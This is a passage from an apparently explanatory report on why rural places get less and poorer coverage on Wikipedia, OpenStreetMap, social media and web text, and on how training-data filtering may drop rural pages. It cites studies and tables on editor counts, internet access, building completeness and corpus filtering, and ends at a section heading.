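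Cebuano Wikipedia does less to remedy urban bias than its article count suggests. wikihistories' *How Australian places are represented on Wikipedia* found that it has far more articles about Australian places than the English edition. They are also spread much more evenly across the continent, because hills and rivers are too. But the articles contain little that the databases did not, and Phiddian reported that volunteers had found grammatical and sometimes factual errors in many of them. Few people read them, as the edition gets tens of thousands of page views a month from the Philippines, while the English Wikipedia gets more than 100 million. Lsjbot has been largely inactive since 2021, partly because of the controversy and partly because it had not attracted the readers and editors Johansson hoped for.

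In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) measured the repetition by running all the non-English editions through a filter designed for messy web text. For each pair of articles, the filter estimates what fraction of their distinct pieces of text appear in both, and it discards near-copies that score above 0.85. It removed 80 per cent of the Cebuano articles and 47 per cent of those in Swedish, where Lsjbot had also written many articles. These figures include the bot's articles on plants and animals. In the edition in Dagbani, a language of Ghana, 48 pages about different places were identical except for their titles.

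The discarded articles seem to have been of little use for training. Tatariya and colleagues trained small language models on Cebuano Wikipedia with and without them, and the model trained without them did 12 per cent better at sorting texts by topic. But removing repetition can also make a small model worse, as it did for Acehnese, an Indonesian language that had only about 13,000 articles before filtering.

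### Does the pattern still hold?

Recent work on maps still shows a difference in detail between urban and rural places. The newer evidence for Wikipedia is more limited, because later researchers have studied parts of the question without repeating the whole county comparison.

Johnson and Lescak wrote in 2022 that many of the American town articles had changed little since the bot wrote them, but their source was the 2016 study. The Australian research is more independent evidence. In the English Wikipedia, wikihistories found 35,077 articles about Australian places, with fewer further from the big cities. Articles about cities made up 0.24 per cent of these but had received 5 per cent of the human edits, about twenty times their share. That fits the American finding that people put more work into articles about urban places. The thin coverage of the outback is compatible with the rural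 surplus in the United States because the Australian maps show articles by area, not per resident. Very few people live in the arid centre, so it may still have many articles per resident.

Roads are now among the more complete parts of OpenStreetMap. Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball (2017) published their estimate as *The world's user-generated road map is more than 80% complete*. A rural gap remains in the United States, where *Mapping the Completeness and Positional Accuracy of OpenStreetMap Road Data* compared the map with the Census Bureau's TIGER data. It found that roads in metropolitan counties were more complete and more accurately placed than those in nonmetropolitan and rural ones. This is a little surprising, because OpenStreetMap imported many of its American roads from an earlier version of TIGER. One possible explanation is that the Census Bureau has since corrected its rural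 road data and nobody has copied the corrections into OpenStreetMap.

City roads are not always better mapped. *Using Open Street Map Data in Environmental Exposure Assessment Studies* found that the completeness of major roads was about 6 per cent lower in Boston than in eastern Massachusetts as a whole, and about 1 per cent lower in Bern than in the surrounding Swiss region. In southern Israel, it was about 62 per cent higher in the city of Beer-Sheva than in its region. The comparison covered only major roads, so the slightly lower figures for Boston and Bern may reflect how volunteers had classified roads rather than missing roads.

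The urban lead is clearer for shops and land use. *Assessing shop completeness in OpenStreetMap for two federal states in Germany* (2021) estimated that OpenStreetMap included between 42 and 100 per cent of shops, depending on the district. Coverage tended to be best in big cities with low unemployment, so a rural location and a weak economy may each have reduced it. The estimates assume that a district is nearly complete once volunteers stop adding many new shops. But volunteers could equally have stopped because they lost interest, which would make the worst-mapped districts look more complete than they are. *Carbon fluxes related to land use and land cover change in Baden-Württemberg* found that urban land and forest in that German state were already well mapped in 2018, while cropland and pasture were still quite incomplete, though volunteers were filling them in quickly. *OSM Points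 of Interest assessment* (Ysebaert, Guérois and colleagues, 2023) tried to use the map to find clusters of services in rural Europe and warned that missing entries made its results uncertain.

*Global contributors, local maps* examined such gaps in one American town, Othello, Washington. In January 2026, a researcher walked along two of its commercial streets and compared every visible business, church and public office with OpenStreetMap. With 9,001 residents, Othello exceeds the Census Bureau's threshold for an urban area, but its economy depends on farming and frozen food. About 24 per cent of its residents live in poverty, compared with 10 per cent statewide.

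Othello's streets were largely complete on the map and most buildings had outlines. Companies such as Meta and Microsoft had mapped some of the roads. But only 29 of the town's 154 institutions were on the map. It included 13 of the 26 national chain businesses and 16 of the other 128 institutions, or one in eight. It showed only four of the 30 institutions with Spanish names or a mainly Hispanic clientele, although 79 per cent of residents are Hispanic or Latino. The study didn't survey a city for comparison, so it doesn't show how much better an urban high street would have done. Since 2007, 122 people had edited Othello's map, but only two had done so on more than ten days. Some of those with the most detailed local knowledge had edited on just one day.

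## Why do rural places attract less and poorer content?

Rural areas have fewer residents for each town, road and river that needs describing. In the United States, this is probably the main reason volunteers describe rural areas badly on Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap. It can't explain why rural people tweet less, because Twitter users aren't trying to cover every place. Lower participation and the design of the services matter more on Twitter. Differences in internet access, age and income explain less than one might expect, at least in the American data.

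### Access, age and income

Poor internet access, the most obvious reason for posting less, can't account for the largest gaps between urban and rural places. Under the plurality rule, core urban counties had 3.5 times as many Twitter users per resident as noncore ones. If everyone in the city was online and people with a connection were equally likely to tweet wherever they lived, lack of access could produce that ratio only if no more than 29 per cent of rural residents were online. For Foursquare, even the lower ratio of 8.7 would require rural access below 12 per cent. Actual access was much higher. Johnson and colleagues left broadband out of their analysis of US counties because rates were already so high that the figures were badly skewed.

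The calculation covers only whether people have a connection. A slow connection may also discourage them from uploading photos or editing a map. Checking in requires a phone signal at the venue, which home broadband doesn't provide. A better test would follow similar rural counties before and after some of them got faster service. If access were the main cause, posts and edits per resident should rise in the counties with faster service and stay flat in the others.

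Hecht and Stephens did not control for age or income, so their results can't show how much of the gap on Twitter or Foursquare comes from remoteness itself. The evidence for Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap is better, because Johnson and colleagues controlled for income, age, ethnicity, voting and the share of white-collar workers. Urban counties led on nine measures of quality, and 70 to 92 per cent of each lead remained after the controls, including 87 per cent of the lead in the share of articles rated C-class or better.

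A county's median age, like its household income, had no association with its share of good articles, but its politics had a clear one. With the other traits held constant, counties where Barack Obama's 2012 vote share was about 15 percentage points higher had a 21 per cent higher share of good articles. The equivalent figure for urban population was 41 per cent. Johnson and colleagues also controlled for land managed by the National Park Service, to separate tourist destinations from other rural counties, but this barely changed the results.

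The American analysis omits education, which overlapped so closely with the other traits that including it would have made the estimates unstable. The white-collar share probably captures part of education's effect, but some of the remaining urban lead may be due to schooling. The Chinese results give some reason to suspect this, since the urban leads in quality there were no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for education and other traits. County averages also describe residents in general, and the few who edit an encyclopedia may be quite unlike their neighbours.

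### Too few people for each place

Johnson and colleagues counted an average of 2,238 residents for every Wikipedia article in core urban counties and 467 in the most rural ones. They call these residents potential local editors, although only a tiny fraction of them ever edit. The number of actual local editors per article is

E = r × N / A

where r is the share of residents who edit articles about their home area, N is the number of residents and A is the number of articles.

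Suppose that one in 2,000 residents edits, a rate invented for illustration, in both urban and rural areas. Core urban counties would have 1.1 local editors per article, and the most rural counties 0.23. If each editor picked one local article at random, about 67 per cent of the urban articles would have at least one local editor, compared with 21 per cent of the rural ones. Equal participation would therefore leave the rural articles worse. To match the urban number of editors per article, rural residents would have to edit at 4.8 times the urban rate.

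The difference in the number of potential editors is far greater for some subjects, such as towns. Wikipedia's volunteers decided that every incorporated town deserves an article, however small. If one in every 2,000 residents edited Wikipedia, New York City would have more than 4,000 people who could work on its article. Orrtanna, Pennsylvania, which had 173 residents, would have about a one in twelve chance of having an editor.

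More readers also find more mistakes. Programmers call this Linus's law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Rural articles have fewer readers to notice errors. In one month, articles about places in the median noncore county received a total of 6,923 page views, compared with 15,600 for the median micropolitan county.

The argument applies to anything more plentiful per resident in the countryside, such as roads, schools and creeks, but not to electoral districts. States draw congressional districts to hold roughly equal numbers of people, so a rural district has about as many potential editors as an urban one. If the shortage of people per place is an important cause, the gap between urban and rural articles should be much smaller for districts than for towns. Johnson and colleagues expected that rural areas could compete with urban ones in covering districts if more of their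 residents took part, but they did not test this.

Dividing residents by articles exaggerates the rural burden somewhat, because a good article about New York City has to cover far more than one about Orrtanna and so needs more editors. But Orrtanna's article still needs somebody who knows the place, and a short article can be as hard to start as a long one if no residents edit.

Rural residents also seem to take part less, since locally focused editors had written less text per resident in rural counties, though the study's definition of local focus may explain some of the difference. Both causes probably contribute, and the other would remain even if rural people edited as often as city people do.

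### Mappers keep to the places they know

Volunteers choose what to map, so coverage also depends on their habits. Thebault-Spieker, Hecht and Terveen (2018), in *Geographic Biases are ‘Born, not Made’*, followed 23,329 people who had edited OpenStreetMap in the contiguous United States up to February 2014. They removed bulk imports and anyone with fewer than five edits, which left 28 million edits to points on the map. They divided each person's edits into three-month periods to check whether the person moved on to other places.

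The busiest 1 per cent of mappers, who had made 68 per cent of the edits, mostly kept to the same areas. They were active in a median of 13 quarters, and over that time a typical member of the group had only five different counties as the one they edited most in a quarter. The kind of place they edited was also consistent. For the median member, the rural share of edits varied by only 11 percentage points across the middle half of the quarters. The paper's title adapts an earlier finding that Wikipedia's most productive editors are unusually active from their first day.

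The study also separated rural counties from poor ones. It counted a county as rural if it was in class 5 or 6 of the six-class scheme, and as high-poverty if at least 20 per cent of its residents were poor. The percentages of mappers in the table were calculated from the study's counts.

| | Rural counties | High-poverty counties |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US population | 15% | 14% |
| Share of US counties | 63% | 24% |
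| Average share of a mapper's edits | about 15% | about 10% |
| Share of mappers who edit mostly there | 13% | 9% |
| Share of the busiest 1% who edit mostly there | 12% | 5% |
| Those mappers' share of all edits there | 38% | 26% |
| Average number of quarters they stay active | 1.65 | 1.55 |
| Same figure for all other mappers | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The typical mapper gave rural counties about the share of effort that their population would predict. The shortage appears when edits are counted per county. If rural counties get 15 per cent of all edits but make up 63 per cent of counties, the average rural county gets about a tenth as many edits as the average metropolitan one. The people-per-place argument predicts this gap when participation is equal.

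High-poverty counties had few edits for their population, and especially few very active mappers. Getting more residents to take part might close much of the gap there, but would probably achieve less in rural counties that aren't poor.

The rural figures overstate how much residents contribute, however, because people can edit a county without living there. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues plotted the edits of the seven busiest rural mappers and found that several concentrated on counties with national parks or forests. Some of these people may have been visitors from cities. Others worked steadily across one region, including a mapper who made most of their edits in thinly populated counties in northern Maine. Only 27 people in the busiest group edited mostly in rural counties, but they made a quarter of all rural edits.

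People who edited mostly in rural counties stopped sooner, but only by about three weeks. The difference is statistically significant and adds a little to the urban lead each year. The study doesn't establish that mapping a rural area makes people give up, because the same pattern would appear if holidaymakers mapped a park and went home, or if residents finished mapping a small town and saw nothing left to add.

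Consistent habits explain why the imbalance lasts better than they explain how it began. Most people live in the same place for longer than three months, so mappers who edit near home would also keep to the same counties. Researchers could separate habit from residence by following mappers who move from a city to the countryside. If those mappers began editing around their new homes, where people live would matter more than what they were used to mapping.

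### What draws an editor to a distant county

Many contributors write about places far from home. *Distance and Attraction* (Thebault-Spieker, Halfaker and colleagues, 2018) examined 644,480 Wikipedia edits, two million OpenStreetMap points and nearly 1.6 million bird sightings reported to eBird, using the plurality rule to decide where each contributor lived. Only 26 per cent of the Wikipedia edits and 23 per cent of the OpenStreetMap points were in the contributor's home county, compared with 57 per cent of the bird sightings.

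They described these flows with a gravity model, which economists use to predict trade between countries. Its traditional form copies Newton's law:

Fᵢⱼ = Mᵢ Mⱼ / Dᵢⱼ²

Here Fᵢⱼ is the number of contributions that people in county i make about county j, Dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two counties, and Mᵢ and Mⱼ are their "masses". In a model of air travel, the masses could be populations. Far more people fly between New York and Los Angeles than between New York and Bangor, Maine, even though Los Angeles is farther away, because its population is much larger.

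The study did not assume that distance always has an exponent of 2. It estimated the exponents from the data:

Fᵢⱼ = c × Mᵢᵃ Mⱼᵇ / Dᵢⱼᵈ

The constant c sets the overall level. The exponent d, known as the friction of distance, determines how quickly contributions fall with distance. Taking logarithms would make the equation linear, but most pairs of counties have no contributions between them, and zero has no logarithm. The study therefore used Poisson regression, a method for counts that allows zeros. It fitted separate models for 561 kinds of content, such as articles about schools or sightings of bald eagles.

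Friction varied widely. It was 1.05 for Wikipedia articles in the politics project, so doubling the distance cut the expected number of edits by about 52 per cent. For golf articles it was 0.1, so doubling the distance cut expected edits by only about 7 per cent. People apparently write about golf courses all over the country but about politics closer to home. On OpenStreetMap, electricity towers had a fairly low friction of 0.66, probably because anyone can spot them in satellite images.

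Thebault-Spieker and colleagues compared the full models with simpler ones that used only distance or only the masses. The full models fitted best on all three services. On Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap, the masses alone predicted contributions almost as well as the full model, and distance alone did much worse. On eBird, where people have to travel to see a bird, the two simpler models did about equally well. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the full models' median score was at least 0.98 for OpenStreetMap and between 0.82 and 0.91 for Wikipedia, depending on the distance the researchers assigned to contributions made at home.

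These scores are high partly because the study measured a county's attraction by how many people had contributed there, and counties with many contributors receive many contributions. The model doesn't explain why a county attracts contributors, which could be because of its population, scenery or fame.

The study offers two possible explanations and tests neither. The first is self-focus, meaning that people write about places where they have lived, and most contributors have lived in cities. If this is right, the urban lead should be largest for subjects with high friction, such as politics. The second is that early coverage attracts more coverage. Cities may have been mapped first, and volunteers may prefer improving a busy part of the map to starting on an empty one. Researchers could check this by comparing similar counties that got their first detailed coverage at different times, perhaps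 because one happened to have an enthusiast.

### Services designed for city life

Across the same counties, the urban lead was about ten times as large for Foursquare check-ins as for Flickr photos. The counties' age and income profiles were the same in both comparisons, so something about the services themselves probably contributed to the difference.

Hecht and Stephens suggested, but did not test, three reasons why Foursquare in particular had failed in rural areas. The first is that check-ins need venues, and a rural user may have only a petrol station and a diner within reach. They wondered whether an app that shared people's locations continuously, as Google Latitude did, would suit such places better.

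The rewards for contributing may also put rural people off. Foursquare named the user who checked in most at a venue its "mayor". Competing for the title may be fun among strangers in a city but awkward in a village where everybody knows who goes to the bar most often. Hecht and Stephens cited the telephone as a precedent, since it also clashed with rural social life when it was new. They also pointed out that people used Foursquare to discover places to go, which is of little use to someone who already knows every café in the area.

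Researchers could separate these explanations by counting check-ins per venue as well as per resident. If a lack of venues were the only cause, a rural diner should get about as many check-ins as a city diner with the same number of customers. Fewer check-ins would point to the rewards, the lack of anything to discover, or poor phone coverage.

Timing may instead explain part of the difference between services. The Foursquare data come from 2010 and early 2011, when the app was less than two years old and required a smartphone. The Flickr collection included photos that people had taken with ordinary cameras and placed on the map by hand. New apps often spread in cities first, so the Foursquare gap might have narrowed later even if the app's design had stayed the same.

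### Fewer newspapers to cite

Wikipedia requires material that readers can check against a published source, and a subject generally needs coverage in independent sources to get its own article. A resident may remember when and why the local cannery closed, but if they add this to Wikipedia without a newspaper report or book to cite, another editor may delete it. In many small towns, the newspaper was the only organisation that regularly published such facts.

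Local news sources are disappearing. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) counted 238 US counties with no locally based source of news in October 2026. That was 26 more than a year earlier, the largest annual increase in at least five years of records. Most of the additional counties were in the Midwest. On average, nearly three newspapers a week had closed. In southern Illinois, the closures left a 130-mile stretch across five counties with essentially no local journalism.

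Medill journalism school's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025) found that digital news providers were almost entirely concentrated in metropolitan areas. The campaign group Rebuild Local News, in *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026), reported that 70 per cent of counties had below-average numbers of local journalists. A few places with many journalists can raise the average above what most counties have, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds. The group also found that many counties had hardly any coverage of education or health.

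A complete lack of local news can explain only a small part of the gap on Wikipedia. The 238 counties without a local news source are about 8 per cent of the national total, and even if all of them were noncore counties, more than four-fifths of noncore counties would still have one. Johnson and colleagues also found that rural articles were poor a decade before the latest closures. Thin local reporting probably affects many more counties than a complete lack of it, and it mainly limits what editors can add about recent events. Editors can still cite old newspapers if a library has kept them.

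OpenStreetMap volunteers can record a shop after walking past it, so the map helps to separate a lack of published sources from the other causes. Rural places were less well described there too, with fewer tags per feature and a smaller share of human work, so missing sources can't be the whole explanation. A more direct test would compare counties that lost their newspaper with similar ones that kept it, to see whether editors added fewer local facts after the closure.

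### What better access would change

Faster connections and more digital training could raise rural participation, which would help most on services where people mainly write about their own lives. If rural residents joined Twitter and posted as often as city residents, the gap in tweets per resident would disappear, regardless of how many geographic features the county had. Articles about electoral districts should also improve. Mapping might improve too, since new volunteers who started with their own rural county would probably keep working on it.

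Most town articles would improve much less. In the invented example above, doubling only the rural editing rate would raise the share of rural articles with a local editor from 21 to 37 per cent, compared with 67 per cent of urban articles. Access also wouldn't give a village more venues to check in to, or reopen its newspaper.

Rural content has better prospects where the main problem is that a low share of residents contribute. High-poverty counties in the United States had fewer OpenStreetMap edits than expected for their population, and education may account for much of the urban lead in China. In such places, skills, free time and the cost of an internet connection could matter more than the number of residents per article.

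## How does the gap differ in lower-income countries?

Lower-income countries have two gaps in coverage, one between them and richer countries and one between their own cities and countryside. Internet access matters much more to this urban-rural gap than it does to the one in the United States. In low-income countries, the difference in access alone could give cities nearly three times as many contributors per resident as rural areas. Many of these cities also have little coverage, and villages may have even less.

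### Fewer people online, especially in villages

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimated that 93 per cent of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2026, compared with 32 per cent in low-income countries. Worldwide, 82 per cent of urban residents and 63 per cent of rural residents were online.

Those worldwide figures mix the urban-rural gap with the gap between richer and poorer countries, since poorer countries also tend to be more rural. ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025) separates the two. In high-income countries, urban residents were only 1.1 times as likely as rural residents to use the internet. In low-income countries, 14 per cent of rural residents were online, little more than a third of the urban rate, so the urban rate must have been about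 40 per cent.

The gaps multiply. In high-income countries, 94 per cent of people were online, so they were 6.7 times as likely to use the internet as rural people in low-income countries:

94/14 = 94/40 × 40/14 ≈ 2.35 × 2.86 ≈ 6.7

The first factor compares high-income countries with the cities of low-income countries, and the second compares those cities with rural areas in the same countries. If low-income countries had the same rural disadvantage as high-income ones, the second factor would be only 1.1, and about 36 per cent of their rural residents would have been online instead of 14 per cent.

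Lack of internet access could not explain the urban-rural gap in Twitter users in the United States, because too many rural people were online. In low-income countries, lack of access could explain a gap nearly as large. If everyone with a connection posted equally often, cities there would have 2.9 times as many contributors per resident as rural areas, not far below the American ratio of 3.5 for Twitter.

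Expensive data also limits what people can do with a connection. According to ITU, the median price of a basic mobile data plan in the least developed countries was 6.1 per cent of average national income per person, compared with 1.2 per cent worldwide. The average mobile broadband subscription carried 3.4 gigabytes a month in low-income countries and 20 in high-income ones. At such prices, people have good reason not to upload photos or load satellite images to trace a road. Rural incomes are usually below the national average, so the cost probably discourages villagers more than city people.

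These access figures are rough. ITU's *Little progress in bridging the urban-rural divide* (2024) reported that the worldwide ratio of urban to rural use had stayed at 1.7 for four years, while the 2025 edition reported that it fell from 1.6 to 1.5 over much the same period. ITU revises past estimates as new data arrive, so differences between editions may not reflect real changes. CADE's *Global connectivity improves, but inequalities persist, ITU index shows* noted that almost 20 per cent of the values in ITU's 2025 connectivity index were estimates or imputations. Because the rural rate in low-income countries is so low, small errors in it can change the ratio substantially. If the rate were 18 per cent instead of 14, the ratio would fall from 2.9 to 2.2.

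### Who writes about poorer countries

In rich countries, local editors write most of the Wikipedia content about their country's places, while outsiders write nearly everything about places in some of the poorest countries. In *Barriers to the Localness of Volunteered Geographic Information*, Sen, Ford and colleagues (2015) measured the share of edits to a country's geotagged articles that came from inside the country, and the share of web sources in those articles that came from the country's own publishers.

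The study located 5.4 million edits from the summer of 2014 by the editors' IP addresses. Locating the publishers of 31.8 million cited links was harder, because a .com address doesn't identify a country, so the study used a classifier trained to combine clues such as the site's registration record and the language of the page. The classifier gave the right country for 91 per cent of 198 pages that people had checked. A simple rule that used the country ending of the web address if there was one, and otherwise guessed the United States, was right for 78 per cent.

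People in the Netherlands made 89.2 per cent of the edits to articles about places in their country, and in the United States, 90.6 per cent of sources were local. In Chad, South Sudan, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the shares of local edits and local sources were both below 0.2 per cent.

Different factors predicted whether edits and sources were local. An edit had 5.8 times the odds of being local if people in the country natively spoke the language of that Wikipedia edition, and the odds were 12 per cent higher for each doubling in the number of broadband users. For sources, the strongest predictor was the number of journal articles the country published, with 41 per cent higher odds for each doubling. These are associations between countries, so they don't prove that publishing more articles or expanding broadband within a country would have the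 same effect.

If a country has a strong publishing industry, articles about it can cite many local sources even when few of its people edit. In the Arabic Wikipedia, only 9 per cent of edits to articles about Iranian places came from Iran, but 73 per cent of the sources did. For Iraq, where Arabic is a native language, only 9 per cent of the sources were local. American editors face a similar problem when they can't cite a local newspaper because it has closed, but some poorer countries may never have had much to cite.

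People in a country may speak a language with a large Wikipedia edition and still contribute little to it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had 13 per cent of the world's French speakers, by the study's estimate, but made essentially no edits to the French Wikipedia, while France made 88 per cent of the edits.

Sen and colleagues report that earlier work mapping Wikipedia's coverage, by their co-author Mark Graham and others, found that broadband was necessary but not sufficient for a country to be covered well. Graham and Bernie Hogan also found that many editors in the Middle East and North Africa chose to write about North America instead of their own region. In the Arabic Wikipedia, articles about places in the United States contained 39 per cent of all citations, while articles about places in Egypt contained only 2.5 per cent. Better access would therefore bring in more editors,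 but not necessarily many more articles about their home towns.

The study counted editors as local to any place in their country, so an editor in Kinshasa would count as local to a Congolese village hundreds of kilometres away. If most Congolese editors live in the capital, the village could have no editors of its own even if the national figure rose. Privacy rules also excluded the least active language editions from the edit data, probably including many African ones.

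### How much web text comes from each region

Language models are trained on much more than Wikipedia. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (Dunn and Adams, 2020) compares where the world's people live with where online text comes from, using 16.65 billion words of Common Crawl text from 2014 to 2017 and 4.14 billion words of tweets from 2017 to early 2019. The last column of the table divides each region's share of the web text by its share of the population, so 1 means the shares are equal.

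| Region | Population | Web text | Tweets | Web text relative to population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 23.3% | 2.7% | 8.0% | 0.1 |
| North Africa | 3.4% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.2 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 10.1% | 2.6% | 6.1% | 0.3 |
| North America | 4.8% | 1.4% | 8.5% | 0.3 |
| Russia | 2.0% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 0.3 |
| Southern Africa | 1.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 0.4 |
| Brazil | 2.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 0.5 |
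| East Asia | 22.3% | 13.2% | 2.3% | 0.6 |
| Middle East | 4.5% | 4.0% | 5.4% | 0.9 |
| Oceania | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5.1% | 1.0 |
| Southeast Asia | 8.4% | 12.1% | 5.9% | 1.4 |
| Central America | 2.9% | 5.3% | 9.3% | 1.8 |
| Central Asia | 2.7% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 2.1 |
| South America without Brazil | 2.9% | 7.0% | 9.7% | 2.4 |
| Western Europe | 5.7% | 14.6% | 19.9% | 2.6 |
| Eastern Europe | 2.4% | 27.4% | 7.8% | 11.4 |

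North America's tiny share of the web text results from how Dunn and Adams located pages. They used the country ending of each web address, such as .ca for Canada, and dropped .com sites because that ending gives no location. American sites rarely use .us, so most of them were left out. Estonian sites often use .ee, which helps explain why Estonia had far more text than its population would predict. The table therefore describes the part of the web with country endings, which can differ greatly from Common Crawl as a whole.

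Restoring the .com sites could increase the amount of text from a poorer country but reduce its share of the total. Suppose India had 100 of the 1,000 words on sites with country endings, or 10 per cent. If the .com sites added 5,000 words, 200 of them Indian, India would have three times as much text but only 5 per cent of the total. The real .com sites might raise or lower a country's share.

The tweets are a useful check on the web text because their locations don't depend on web addresses. They also contained too little from South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa relative to population, but the shortfall was smaller than in the web text. India has about 18 per cent of the world's people, but its share of the web text was 17.3 percentage points below its share of the population, and its share of the tweets was 14.2 points below.

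Latin America, by contrast, produces more than its share of text despite being poorer than Western Europe. Its three rows in the table add up to 8.6 per cent of the population, 13.6 per cent of the web text and 21.9 per cent of the tweets. The reason may be that so many of its people write in Spanish, which has a large audience online.

Internet access and income explained only part of the differences between countries. The correlation between a country's population and its amount of web text was 0.39, and it rose to 0.49 when Dunn and Adams adjusted population for internet use. The adjusted figure therefore accounted for about a quarter of the variation between countries (0.49 squared is 0.24). For tweets, adjusting for income per person worked better and raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.60. Dunn and Adams suggested that Twitter users were wealthier than people who published web pages,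 or that the result may have come from collecting tweets only within 50 kilometres of 10,000 cities, since city people tend to be richer. Because of that sampling, the tweets also can't show how much people in remote villages wrote.

### Poorly mapped cities and the people who filled them in

Living in a city does not guarantee good coverage. *A spatio-temporal analysis investigating completeness and inequalities of global urban building data* examined 13,189 cities with about half of the world's population. The researchers trained a model on places with good building records, then used satellite, population and other data to estimate the total building area in each city. They compared these estimates with the buildings recorded in OpenStreetMap at the start of 2023.

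The average city had 24 per cent of its estimated building area on the map. The average was 71 per cent in Europe and Central Asia, but 30 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, 20 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 9 per cent in South Asia. Cities of more than 1.5 million people averaged 41 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for those with 50,000 to 200,000.

The results did not simply follow the level of development, which the study measured with a regional index of health, education and income:

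| Development level | Cities | Average completeness | Share of map data from humanitarian mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,289 | 28% | 52.3% |
| Medium | 4,960 | 15% | 30.3% |
| High | 3,883 | 17% | 15.8% |
| Very high | 1,967 | 59% | 2.1% |

Cities at the lowest level were better mapped than those at the two middle levels, which the researchers attributed to organised humanitarian mapping since 2015. Groups such as the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team recruit online volunteers to map buildings and roads in places where aid workers need maps, often after a disaster. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in Guinea, Médecins Sans Frontières used OpenStreetMap to find affected communities. The Clinton Health Access Initiative used it to find buildings its field teams needed to cover in anti-malaria campaigns.

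Subtracting the humanitarian volunteers' share of mapped buildings gives a rough idea of what they added. Completeness would fall to about 13 per cent at the lowest level of development, 10 per cent at the medium level and 14 per cent at the high level, but would stay at 58 per cent at the very high level. The poorest cities would lose most of their advantage over the middle groups. The true effect could be smaller or larger, because other people might have drawn some of the same buildings and because the calculation applies a group's overall share to its average city.

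Organisers decide which places receive this kind of mapping help, and cities in Tanzania and Uganda had much better coverage than those in Ethiopia and Egypt. Mapping became more even across the world's cities after 2014, but the trend stalled around 2019, and by one measure inequality began to rise again in 2021.

Remote mapping can add places to the map without adding much local knowledge, as the bulk imports did in rural America. *Analyzing the localness of OSM data* found that the regions where outsiders had contributed an exceptionally high share of the data were mostly in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A volunteer in Germany can trace a building in Malawi from a satellite image but usually can't tell whether it is a clinic, a church or a shop. The outlines help a team that has to visit every house but are much less useful to someone looking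 for the clinic.

### Languages with many speakers and little text

Rural people in poorer countries often speak a language with few readers online. Many learn to write in a different language, such as English or French, and may use it when they post in public, while using their first language at home, on the radio and in voice messages. A mainly spoken language can therefore have millions of speakers, some of them online every day, and still add almost nothing to a text corpus. Wikipedia makes this worse by requiring published sources, which excludes an elder's account of how a village got its name.

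The gap in access also means that a language spoken mainly in the countryside has fewer speakers online. At the ITU rates for low-income countries, a language with a million speakers, all living in cities, would have about 400,000 of them online. A language of the same size with 90 per cent of its speakers in rural areas would have only about 166,000, before accounting for any difference in schooling or in the habit of writing the language.

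Counting what these speakers write is difficult too. Dunn and Adams used software that could recognise 464 languages, so it would have mislabelled text in any other. Only 205 languages had at least 100,000 words in the web text, and only 97 did in the tweets. The 20 most common languages made up 87.9 per cent of the web text. According to *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025), Africa alone has more than 2,000 languages, most with very little data for training or testing language software.

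People who are already online often adapt to the larger languages. Oyemike and colleagues surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of the 385 whose answers they could classify, 51.9 per cent had encountered cultural or linguistic problems, such as a system misunderstanding their accent or dialect. Some coped by rephrasing, avoiding certain languages or writing in a more standard or Western style. The survey left out people who don't use AI, who probably include most rural speakers of the smaller languages.

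### The missing comparison within countries

None of these content studies compares villages with cities within a single African, South Asian or Latin American country. Sen and colleagues analyzed whole countries, Dunn and Adams collected tweets around cities, and the study of OpenStreetMap buildings excluded rural areas. Johnson and colleagues' comparison of Chinese prefectures comes closest, but China's secrecy law makes it a poor guide to Nigeria or Peru.

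*From Footprints to Functions* describes OpenBuildingMap, a worldwide dataset that includes OpenStreetMap's buildings, and measures completeness both by country and in smaller squares that can reveal differences within a country. Most countries scored about as well as those whose buildings are known to be fully mapped. However, the country score can overstate completeness because it counts a square as covered if it contains any buildings at all, so a district with a few outlines would score as well as one where volunteers had drawn every house.

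The access figures suggest that rural areas in low-income countries have far fewer contributors per resident than cities do. They don't necessarily have less content per resident, because bots and humanitarian volunteers could have produced a rural surplus there, as bots and bulk imports did in the United States. Researchers could check by sorting Wikipedia articles and OpenStreetMap features with the Degree of Urbanisation grid. They would need to count contributions from residents, outsiders and software separately, and allow for errors in the grid's population estimates.

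## What happens to rural text when web pages become training data?

Developers discard most web pages before they train a language model, and many rural pages have features that could make them more likely to be discarded. There is little direct evidence that rural pages are removed more often. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) tested a copy of the quality filter that OpenAI used for its 2020 model GPT-3. The filter scored articles from rural school newspapers slightly lower than articles from urban ones. Later audits of filters have compared countries, dialects or topics, but not rural and urban text.

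Web pages usually go through six steps, though the order varies between developers.

| Step | Why a rural page might drop out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Few other sites link to it | Inference |
| Language identification | It mixes languages or consists mostly of names | Measured by world region only |
| Rules on length and layout | It is short, or mostly lists and numbers | Measured by world region only |
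| Quality classifier | It doesn't read like news, books or Wikipedia | Measured once for rural text, on school newspapers |
| Removal of duplicates | It shares a template with other pages | Measured on bot-written articles, but not on those about American towns |
| Weighting of sources | Web pages count for less than Wikipedia | Weights known for GPT-3, effect on rural text inferred |

*From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German-language model for phones, reports how many pages filtering removed from one crawl. Of 2.3 billion pages, 19.2 million were classified as German. Rules about lines and whole documents cut these to 3.7 million. Checks on web addresses and profanity removed few more, but removing duplicates left only 1.9 million, about one German page in ten. When so few pages survive, even a small gap in survival rates can matter. If 10 per cent of urban pages survived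 but only 8 per cent of rural ones, the corpus would have a fifth fewer rural pages than if both had survived at 10 per cent.

### Getting into the crawl

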